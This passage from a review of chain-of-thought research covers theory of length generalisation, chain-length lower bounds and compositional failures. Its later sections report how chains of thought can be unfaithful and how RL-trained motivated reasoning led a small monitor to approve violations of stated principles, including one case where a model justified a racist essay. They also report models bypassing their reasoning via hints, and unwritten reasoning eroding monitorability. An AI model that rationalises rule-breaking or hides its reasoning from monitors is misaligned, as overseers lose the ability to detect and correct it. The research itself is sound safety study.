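Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, work out which tasks a transformer can learn on short inputs and then perform on longer ones, without a chain of thought. A task meets their criterion if it has a program in C-RASP, a very small programming language. A C-RASP program can count the positions that meet a condition, add and compare such counts, and refer to nearby positions or to positions at regular intervals. It can decide whether a string has more ones than zeros by counting both and comparing the counts, but no C-RASP program can compute parity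 (whether the number of ones is even or odd).

A C-RASP program can copy a text if no token occurs twice. At each step, the model finds where the token it just wrote appears in the original and writes the token that follows. This method fails if a token occurs several times and is followed by different tokens, and Huang and colleagues prove that no other C-RASP program works in that case either.

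Their theorem concerns an idealised form of training. For each length $n$, the procedure picks a transformer that performs the task perfectly on all inputs up to length $n/2$ and is close to the simplest such transformer, measured by its layers, attention heads, numerical precision and weights. If a C-RASP program exists for the task, then beyond some value of $n$, which the theorem does not give, the chosen transformer is also correct on every input up to length $n$. The theorem doesn't show that transformers must fail on tasks without such a program, and it covers transformers with learned position markers or none, not the RoPE method described earlier.

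Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. The transformers succeeded on the 13 of 17 artificial languages that had a C-RASP program and failed on the other four. Results on eight algorithmic tasks followed the same pattern.

Large pretrained models fit the theory less well. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra et al., 2025) tested Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On strings of up to 50 characters, the models copied repeated characters almost perfectly, although this task has no program, but were poor at finding the character next to the first occurrence of another, which does have one. The predicted weakness did appear when the models copied longer texts, which were meaningless Latin-like paragraphs of about 500 tokens. Their mistakes mostly began at words that were followed by different words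 in different parts of the text.

### How short can the chain be?

A transformer can solve the parity problem by writing the running parity. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a much shorter chain of thought would not work. Any chain of thought for parity that a hard-attention transformer can produce under those assumptions has length $\Omega(N)$, where $N$ is the number of bits. This means that there is a constant $c > 0$ such that, for long strings, the longest chain needed has at least $cN$ tokens.

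The main assumption is *unique hard attention*, which means that each attention head, the component that picks out earlier text, reads only from the single position with the highest score. The numbers of layers and heads must also stay bounded as the input grows. But the theorem allows a different transformer for every input length, and the vectors inside it may grow.

Each head reads only one position, but every bit can influence which one. A single head can therefore tell whether a string contains a zero anywhere, so the result isn't obvious. To limit this influence, the proof fixes some of the input bits so that they draw the heads' attention. Each internal value then depends on only a limited number of the remaining bits. If the chain is short, fixing a few more bits determines every token in it, including the answer, while many bits are still free. But flipping any free bit changes the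 parity, so that answer must be wrong for some inputs.

The constant $c$ can be less than 1. Amiri and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of up to 500 bits and found that writing only every second or third running parity still worked. Replacing those parities with meaningless dots did not work, so the content of the chain mattered as well as its length. They prove similar lower bounds for multiplication, for finding a median and for deciding whether a path connects two points in a network.

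These results don't set a minimum chain-of-thought length for a deployed model. The theorem covers only attention heads that read one position, while real heads blend information from many. It is also a worst-case result that gives no value for $c$, so it doesn't rule out a model answering correctly on a 50-bit string without writing anything first. A model that can run code can also count the ones with a short program.

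The choice of assumptions matters a lot, as *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) shows with a different idealisation. It assumes that wherever the input is cut in two, only a fixed number of bits summarising the first part, plus a fixed number of individual tokens from it, can cross the cut while the model produces one token. Parity then needs no chain, because one bit is enough to pass on the parity of the first part. Deciding whether ones outnumber zeros becomes hard, because the summary has to include the size of the lead, and the paper proves that this task needs a chain that grows at least in proportion to the input. In Huang and colleagues' framework, where the summary may grow slowly with the input, the same task needs no chain.

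Tomlinson and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on majority, on finding three numbers with a given sum, and on finding paths in networks. With reasoning switched off, accuracy fell to chance as the inputs grew. With reasoning on, it was nearly perfect, and the number of reasoning tokens rose roughly in line with input size. The team then replaced the built-in reasoning with a written chain of fixed length. On the number and network tasks, 50 or 100 words were too few for the larger inputs, but 200 were enough for the largest inputs tested. If developers cap reasoning length to save money, accuracy will therefore probably drop once inputs grow large enough.

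### New combinations of familiar steps

A problem can also be new without being longer. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on an artificial task so that they knew exactly what was in the training data. One of the task's two operations moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem requires two operations in a row, and the chain of thought shows the result of the first.

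The models' full output was correct 100% of the time on combinations of operations seen in training. This fell to 0.01% when Zhao and colleagues trained on three of the four possible combinations and tested on the fourth. The written intermediate step was still always right, but the final answer almost never was. Apparently the models carried out the first operation and then continued with a familiar combination instead of the one requested.

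Reversing the order gave the opposite result. Models that had only seen the alphabet shift done first were told to move the first letter first. They always wrote the wrong intermediate step but always reached the right answer. The two operations give the same answer in either order, so APPLE becomes CCYRN both ways. Changes to problem length and format also caused failures. Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning depends on how closely a problem matches the training data, regardless of model size.

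The paper supports the claim with a theorem that the error on new problems is at most the training error plus a term that grows with the distance between the training and test data. But a high upper limit only allows the error to be high and doesn't predict that it will be. If none of the test problems could have appeared in training, the limit is higher than the largest possible error, so it doesn't constrain the error at all.

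The experiment is stronger evidence, at least for small models with narrow training. With only two operations and three combinations, memorising the combinations fits the data as well as learning each operation separately, but a large model has seen common operations in a huge number of combinations. Zhao and colleagues report the same overall trend in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, though both are still fairly small. Adding examples of the new combination, at just 0.015% of the data, was generally enough to fix the failure.

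Fangcong Yin and colleagues got better results on new combinations of skills by changing the format of the training data. Their abstract in FoRLM's list of contributed talks describes a similar failure, in which models trained on worked examples of separate skills are poor at combining them. In ordinary examples, the reasoning for a skill always comes straight after the question. To use two skills in one answer, a model has to start the second piece of reasoning after the first, which it has not been trained to do.

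*Learning Composable Chains-of-Thought* (2025) describes a remedy for failures on new combinations of skills. Yin and colleagues tag the reasoning for each skill and put random letters before some of it, to stand in for reasoning about another skill. The model learns to carry out its skill after other text, without seeing examples that combine two real skills. They then either train one model on both skills or merge two separately trained models. On string operations and language tasks, this beat ordinary training on both skills with the same amount of data. Adding a small number of combined examples, made from the model's own correct answers, improved the results further. So some failures on new combinations come from the format of the training examples rather than a fixed limit of chains of thought.

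### Solving an open problem

Large models have also solved open problems. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. It released the proof that month with a Lean version. The result implies two other central conjectures of analysis in every dimension, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Because the local smoothing conjecture was open, the models had no finished proof to repeat.

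That is hard to reconcile with a sweeping reading of Zhao and colleagues' title, in which all such reasoning is an illusion. Their narrower claim, that success depends on closeness to the training data, is harder to test. The individual steps of a new proof may closely resemble steps in published mathematics, and nobody has a way to measure how far a whole proof lies from a large model's training data. Without such a measure, a defender of the claim can attribute any success to the problem being close enough to that data.

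A single proof also can't show how much of the success came from the chain of thought rather than the model's knowledge, the number of attempts or the checking. Zhao and colleagues could isolate one cause because they controlled all the model's data, but their experiment used only two operations. It shows how reasoning can fail when training is narrow. The proof shows that a large model with broad training can solve at least one problem that had been open for decades. Neither result measures how often large models succeed on unfamiliar problems.

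## Does the written reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

A chain of thought can help a model find the right answer and still misrepresent how the model found it. Researchers look for three properties that are easy to confuse. A chain of thought is *valid* if its steps are correct. It is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. It is *monitorable* if someone reading it can tell whether the model is doing something harmful or forbidden.

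Suppose the pencil problem comes with a stray note that gives the answer as 25. A model might copy that number and then write "7 × 12 = 84, and 84 − 59 = 25". The steps are valid, but the chain of thought is unfaithful, and a teacher checking for copying would find no sign of it. If the model instead writes "7 × 12 = 82, but the note has 25, so the answer is 25", the arithmetic is wrong, but the text is faithful and shows the copying. If the model wrote the same thing in a private code, the text would still be faithful, but the teacher couldn't read it.

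*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring monitorability by testing whether a human can follow the text and whether it contains all the reasoning the model needed. The paper distinguishes these from faithfulness and from consistency, which only requires the reasoning to match the final answer. The copied solution to the pencil problem is consistent because it leads to 25, even though it had no part in producing that number.

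Safety researchers care about this question because people may be able to read a harmful plan in a chain of thought before the model acts on it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that further training could remove this opportunity. Heavy use of RL could make the text drift from readable language. Rewarding the chain of thought directly could teach a model to write what scores well instead of what drives its decisions. Even training the final answers to look good might have some of this effect, because largely the same weights produce the answers and the chain of thought.

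### Chess reasoning that stopped matching the move

In the workshop's chess talk, RL improved a model's play while its reasoning diverged from its moves. In the later conference version, *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on two main kinds of example. "Best Move" examples give a position and the strongest move, without reasoning. "Best Line" examples give the next four to six moves, counting both players', and end with an estimate of how much the position improves or worsens. The team added smaller amounts of other data to both sets, then ran RL on four chess tasks, rewarding the answers but not the quality of the reasoning.

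A second language model, gpt-oss-120b, read 400 responses from each model and scored faithfulness, meaning how well the reasoning fitted the chosen move, from 1 to 10. It also scored how effective and efficient the reasoning was. The reasoning scores below are averages of all three. Move quality runs from 0 for the worst legal move to 1 for the best, as ranked by a chess engine.

| Fine-tuning data | Move quality after RL | Reasoning score before RL | Reasoning score after RL |
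|---|---|---|---|
| Best Move | 0.82 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Best Line | 0.75 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Best Move, then Best Line | 0.83 | 5.1 | 4.8 |

In one response, the Best Move model's written reasoning discussed moving its king to f2 and activating its rooks, but its answer was b2–b3, a move it had not mentioned. The judge gave this response 1 out of 10 for faithfulness. Faithfulness fell sharply after RL, but the model's statements about the board became more accurate in one narrow sense, as the share of the moves it mentioned that were legal rose from 48% to 83%.

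Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that Best Move training taught the model to pick a strong move immediately, so its reasoning became a poor attempt to justify a move it had already chosen. Best Line training may instead have taught it how a game unfolds, which it could then put into words. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly. Best Line data also doesn't always help. In a smaller run with the same kind of mix, the average reasoning score fell from 4.7 to 3.1.

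The judge's faithfulness scores are fairly rough. They had a correlation of 0.68 with one author's blind ratings and only 0.43 with another's. The judge also checked whether the written argument was consistent with the move, which is not the same as faithfulness as defined above. When a model recommends one move and plays another, the written argument almost certainly didn't produce the move. But when the two match, the model may still have picked the move first and written an argument to fit.

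*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), another chess paper, replaces the judge with a mechanical check. The model's reasoning gives a win rate for each candidate move, and the check tests whether the model then chooses the move with the highest rate. This removes the judge's errors but still tests only consistency.

### Search steps from the wrong maze

Reasoning in ordinary prose is hard to check because readers can disagree about what a sentence means and whether it follows. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) chose a task where a program can check every step. They trained small transformers from scratch to find routes through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, using logs from the A* search algorithm as the chain of thought.

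A* keeps a list of cells it could explore next. Each cell's score is the number of steps needed to reach it plus the remaining distance to the goal, ignoring walls. The algorithm explores the cell with the lowest score, adds its open neighbours to the list and repeats until it reaches the goal. The log records each of these operations, so a program can replay them and catch any illegal one, such as entering a wall.

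A model trained on 500,000 mazes with routes but no logs of the search steps solved 10.0% of new mazes. Adding the correct logs raised this to 79.9%. The team then shuffled the logs, so that each maze had the right route but the log from a different maze. The model trained on this data solved 83.3%, although none of its correct routes came with a valid log. The team also trained two models on more open, cave-like mazes, one with correct logs and one with shuffled logs. On a type of maze that neither had seen in training, the model trained on shuffled logs solved 95.4% and the one trained on correct logs solved 62.1%.

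GRPO rewards only the route, so it's unsurprising that it didn't reliably make the logs more valid. For the model trained on caves with correct logs, GRPO raised success on similar mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct routes with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the model trained on the first type of maze, that share stayed at about 98%.

Nobody has a firm explanation for why irrelevant logs help. Valmeekam and colleagues speculate that intermediate text acts as an addition to the prompt and can make a correct answer more likely even if it means nothing to a human reader. In a smaller experiment, shuffling a few of the logs hurt accuracy, but shuffling all of them restored it. This suggests that consistent training data mattered more than correct data.

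These results undermine the common inference that if writing out steps improves a model's answers, the steps must describe how it solved the problem. They don't settle whether large models' reasoning is faithful. The checking program tests only whether a log is valid, meaning a correct run of A*. A model could still depend heavily on an invalid log by using it in some other way. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to change the log and see whether the route changes too.

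Shuffling also removed any reason for the model to connect the log to the maze, whereas large models learn from human text in which the reasoning is usually related to the question. Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, so the effect isn't limited to tiny models. But content clearly matters in some tasks. In the parity experiments described earlier, transformers failed when meaningless dots replaced the running parities. Valmeekam and colleagues accept that intermediate text can have a meaning people can interpret, but they claim it doesn't need one to be useful.

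### Reasoning that misleads a monitor

Even a faithful chain of thought can mislead if the reasoning behind it is biased. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) used RL to give Llama 3 8B Instruct a preference. They rewarded compliance with harmful requests in one setting and harmless preferences in the other four, such as choosing a smaller payment now over a larger one later. In the test prompts, they instructed the model to follow a "constitution", a list of principles that conflicted with the trained preference.

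Over ten rounds of training, the models broke these principles more and more often, and wrote justifications for doing so. In one chain of thought, the model concluded that a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would raise awareness and lead to change. Howe and Carroll call this *motivated reasoning*, in which the model works towards a fixed conclusion by emphasizing the reasons for it and downplaying those against. The chain of thought might accurately record that process, so motivated reasoning is a separate problem from unfaithfulness.

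They then used the original Llama model as a monitor and asked it whether each response respected the constitution. In a growing number of cases, the monitor caught a violation when it saw only the final answer but approved the same answer when it also saw the reasoning. A stronger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this error in at most two of about 60 cases. This matters because developers often choose small monitors to save time and money. Passing doubtful cases to a larger model wouldn't help much, since a monitor that approves an answer because of the reasoning is unlikely to flag it as doubtful.

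The count covers only cases where the reasoning misled the monitor and leaves out any where it helped, so it doesn't show that monitors would do better overall without the reasoning. The experiments also used a single 8-billion-parameter model, one run per setting, and training data that always rewarded the wrong behaviour. In the main tests, the prompt asked the model for its preferred answer before it went through the principles, which makes after-the-fact justification more likely. When Howe and Carroll repeated the tests with a direct instruction to follow the constitution, the models complied more, but in most settings compliance still fell as training went on.

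### Reading activations instead of text

A monitor can also use a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while producing each token. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) compares text monitors with an activation monitor for predicting whether a reasoning model's final answer will be safe. The text monitors included GPT-4.1, which read the chain of thought, and a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task. The activation monitor was a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The probe predicted unsafe answers more reliably than the text monitors.

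So the activations contain useful information that monitors reading the text miss. This is some evidence against faithfulness, since a good reader should be able to predict the answer from a complete account of the model's reasoning. But the text might contain the information in a form the monitors failed to recognise. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the pattern the probe found.

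Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, found a similar gap in mathematics. They studied five reasoning models, including the 7B version of Olmo 3 Think, and looked for the steps each model needed to reach the right answer. Probes on the activations distinguished these steps from removable ones with at least 80% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the same text, was at most 60% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes used only activations from the step itself, which reflect that step and the text before it, so the signal was present before the model wrote the later steps that depended on that one.

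The comparison slightly favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled examples while Gemini got only instructions, and because the labels came from a method based on the model's internals. Nikankin and colleagues therefore repeated the test with other labels. They also trained a text classifier on the same task, and it did better than Gemini but worse than the probes.

Probes also require access to the model's internals, which outside users of commercial models usually don't have. Even a wrong chain of thought is much easier for a human reviewer to question than a probe's output, which is a bare probability with no argument to examine.

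### Training models to depend on their reasoning

If training can weaken the link between reasoning and answer, it may also be able to strengthen it. A workshop poster presented FRIT, a method meant to do this with training pairs made by altering single reasoning steps. *LIFT* (Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) describes a revised and renamed version that uses weighted fine-tuning.

The method takes a chain of thought, replaces one step with an irrelevant fact of the same general kind, and has the model continue from there. In the pencil problem, "9 × 5 = 45" might replace "7 × 12 = 84". If 25 remains just as likely an answer, the multiplication step had little influence. For a question $q$, an original chain $r$ and an answer $a$, the score of step $i$ is

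$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r^{(i)})$$

where $r^{(i)}$ is the chain with step $i$ replaced and everything after it rewritten. A score of 0 means the change made no difference, and a score of 1 means it made the original answer about 2.7 times less likely.

LIFT keeps the altered chains that score between 0.5 and 8. In chains that score lower, the model has usually ignored or corrected the false step, and chains that score higher are mostly incoherent. LIFT then trains the model on the text after the false step, giving more weight to higher-scoring examples. It doesn't train the model on the false step itself, so the model shouldn't learn to insert irrelevant facts.

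The average score rose for all three models on all three tests. For Qwen3-8B on the GSM8K word problems, it went from 0.58 to 1.33. Roughly speaking, replacing a step had made the answer 1.8 times less likely and now made it 3.8 times less likely. The largest relative gains came on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining facts, but scores there started very low. Qwen3-4B went from 0.03 to 0.58. Scores also rose on a different measure, which cuts the chain short instead of altering it, so the models hadn't merely adapted to one kind of edit.

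There are several reasons for caution:

- The comparison models had been through SFT on final answers without reasoning. That might itself have weakened their dependence on the chain of thought, which would make LIFT's gains look larger.
- Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy, but Mistral-7B scored 41% on GSM8K after LIFT, against 50% for its comparison model, and the stated error ranges don't overlap.
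- A model that notices a false step and recovers from it gets a low score. Training for high scores could therefore make a model easier to derail.
- A chain of thought can influence the answer without mentioning everything else that did, such as a note with the answer on it.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) addresses the last of these problems more directly. Its arithmetic questions came with hints, 75% of which were correct, so a model could score about 75% by following the hint without doing the sum. Under ordinary RL, models increasingly used the hint straight from the prompt, bypassing the written reasoning. The paper's modified training methods made the chain of thought more faithful in this setting. The researchers knew exactly what the shortcut was, but in ordinary use developers often don't know which shortcuts a model might take, so they can't easily tell whether the training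 has worked.

### Monitoring as models improve

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) breaks chain-of-thought monitoring into five conditions that must all hold, and proposes an indicator for each. One condition is that the monitor catches the harm. Howe and Carroll's small monitor failed this condition even though the reasoning was written down, so training for faithfulness wouldn't have fixed the problem. A better monitor wouldn't help if the model had never written its reasoning down.

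Unwritten reasoning is likely to become a bigger problem. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

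Monitoring is most likely to work on tasks that a model can't do without writing, because the model then has to do part of the computation in the text. Howe and Carroll cite earlier evidence that chains of thought tend to be more faithful in such cases. But these tasks differ between models. If pretraining keeps improving what models can do without writing, the next model may not need visible reasoning for a task that requires it today, and developers will have to retest each new model.
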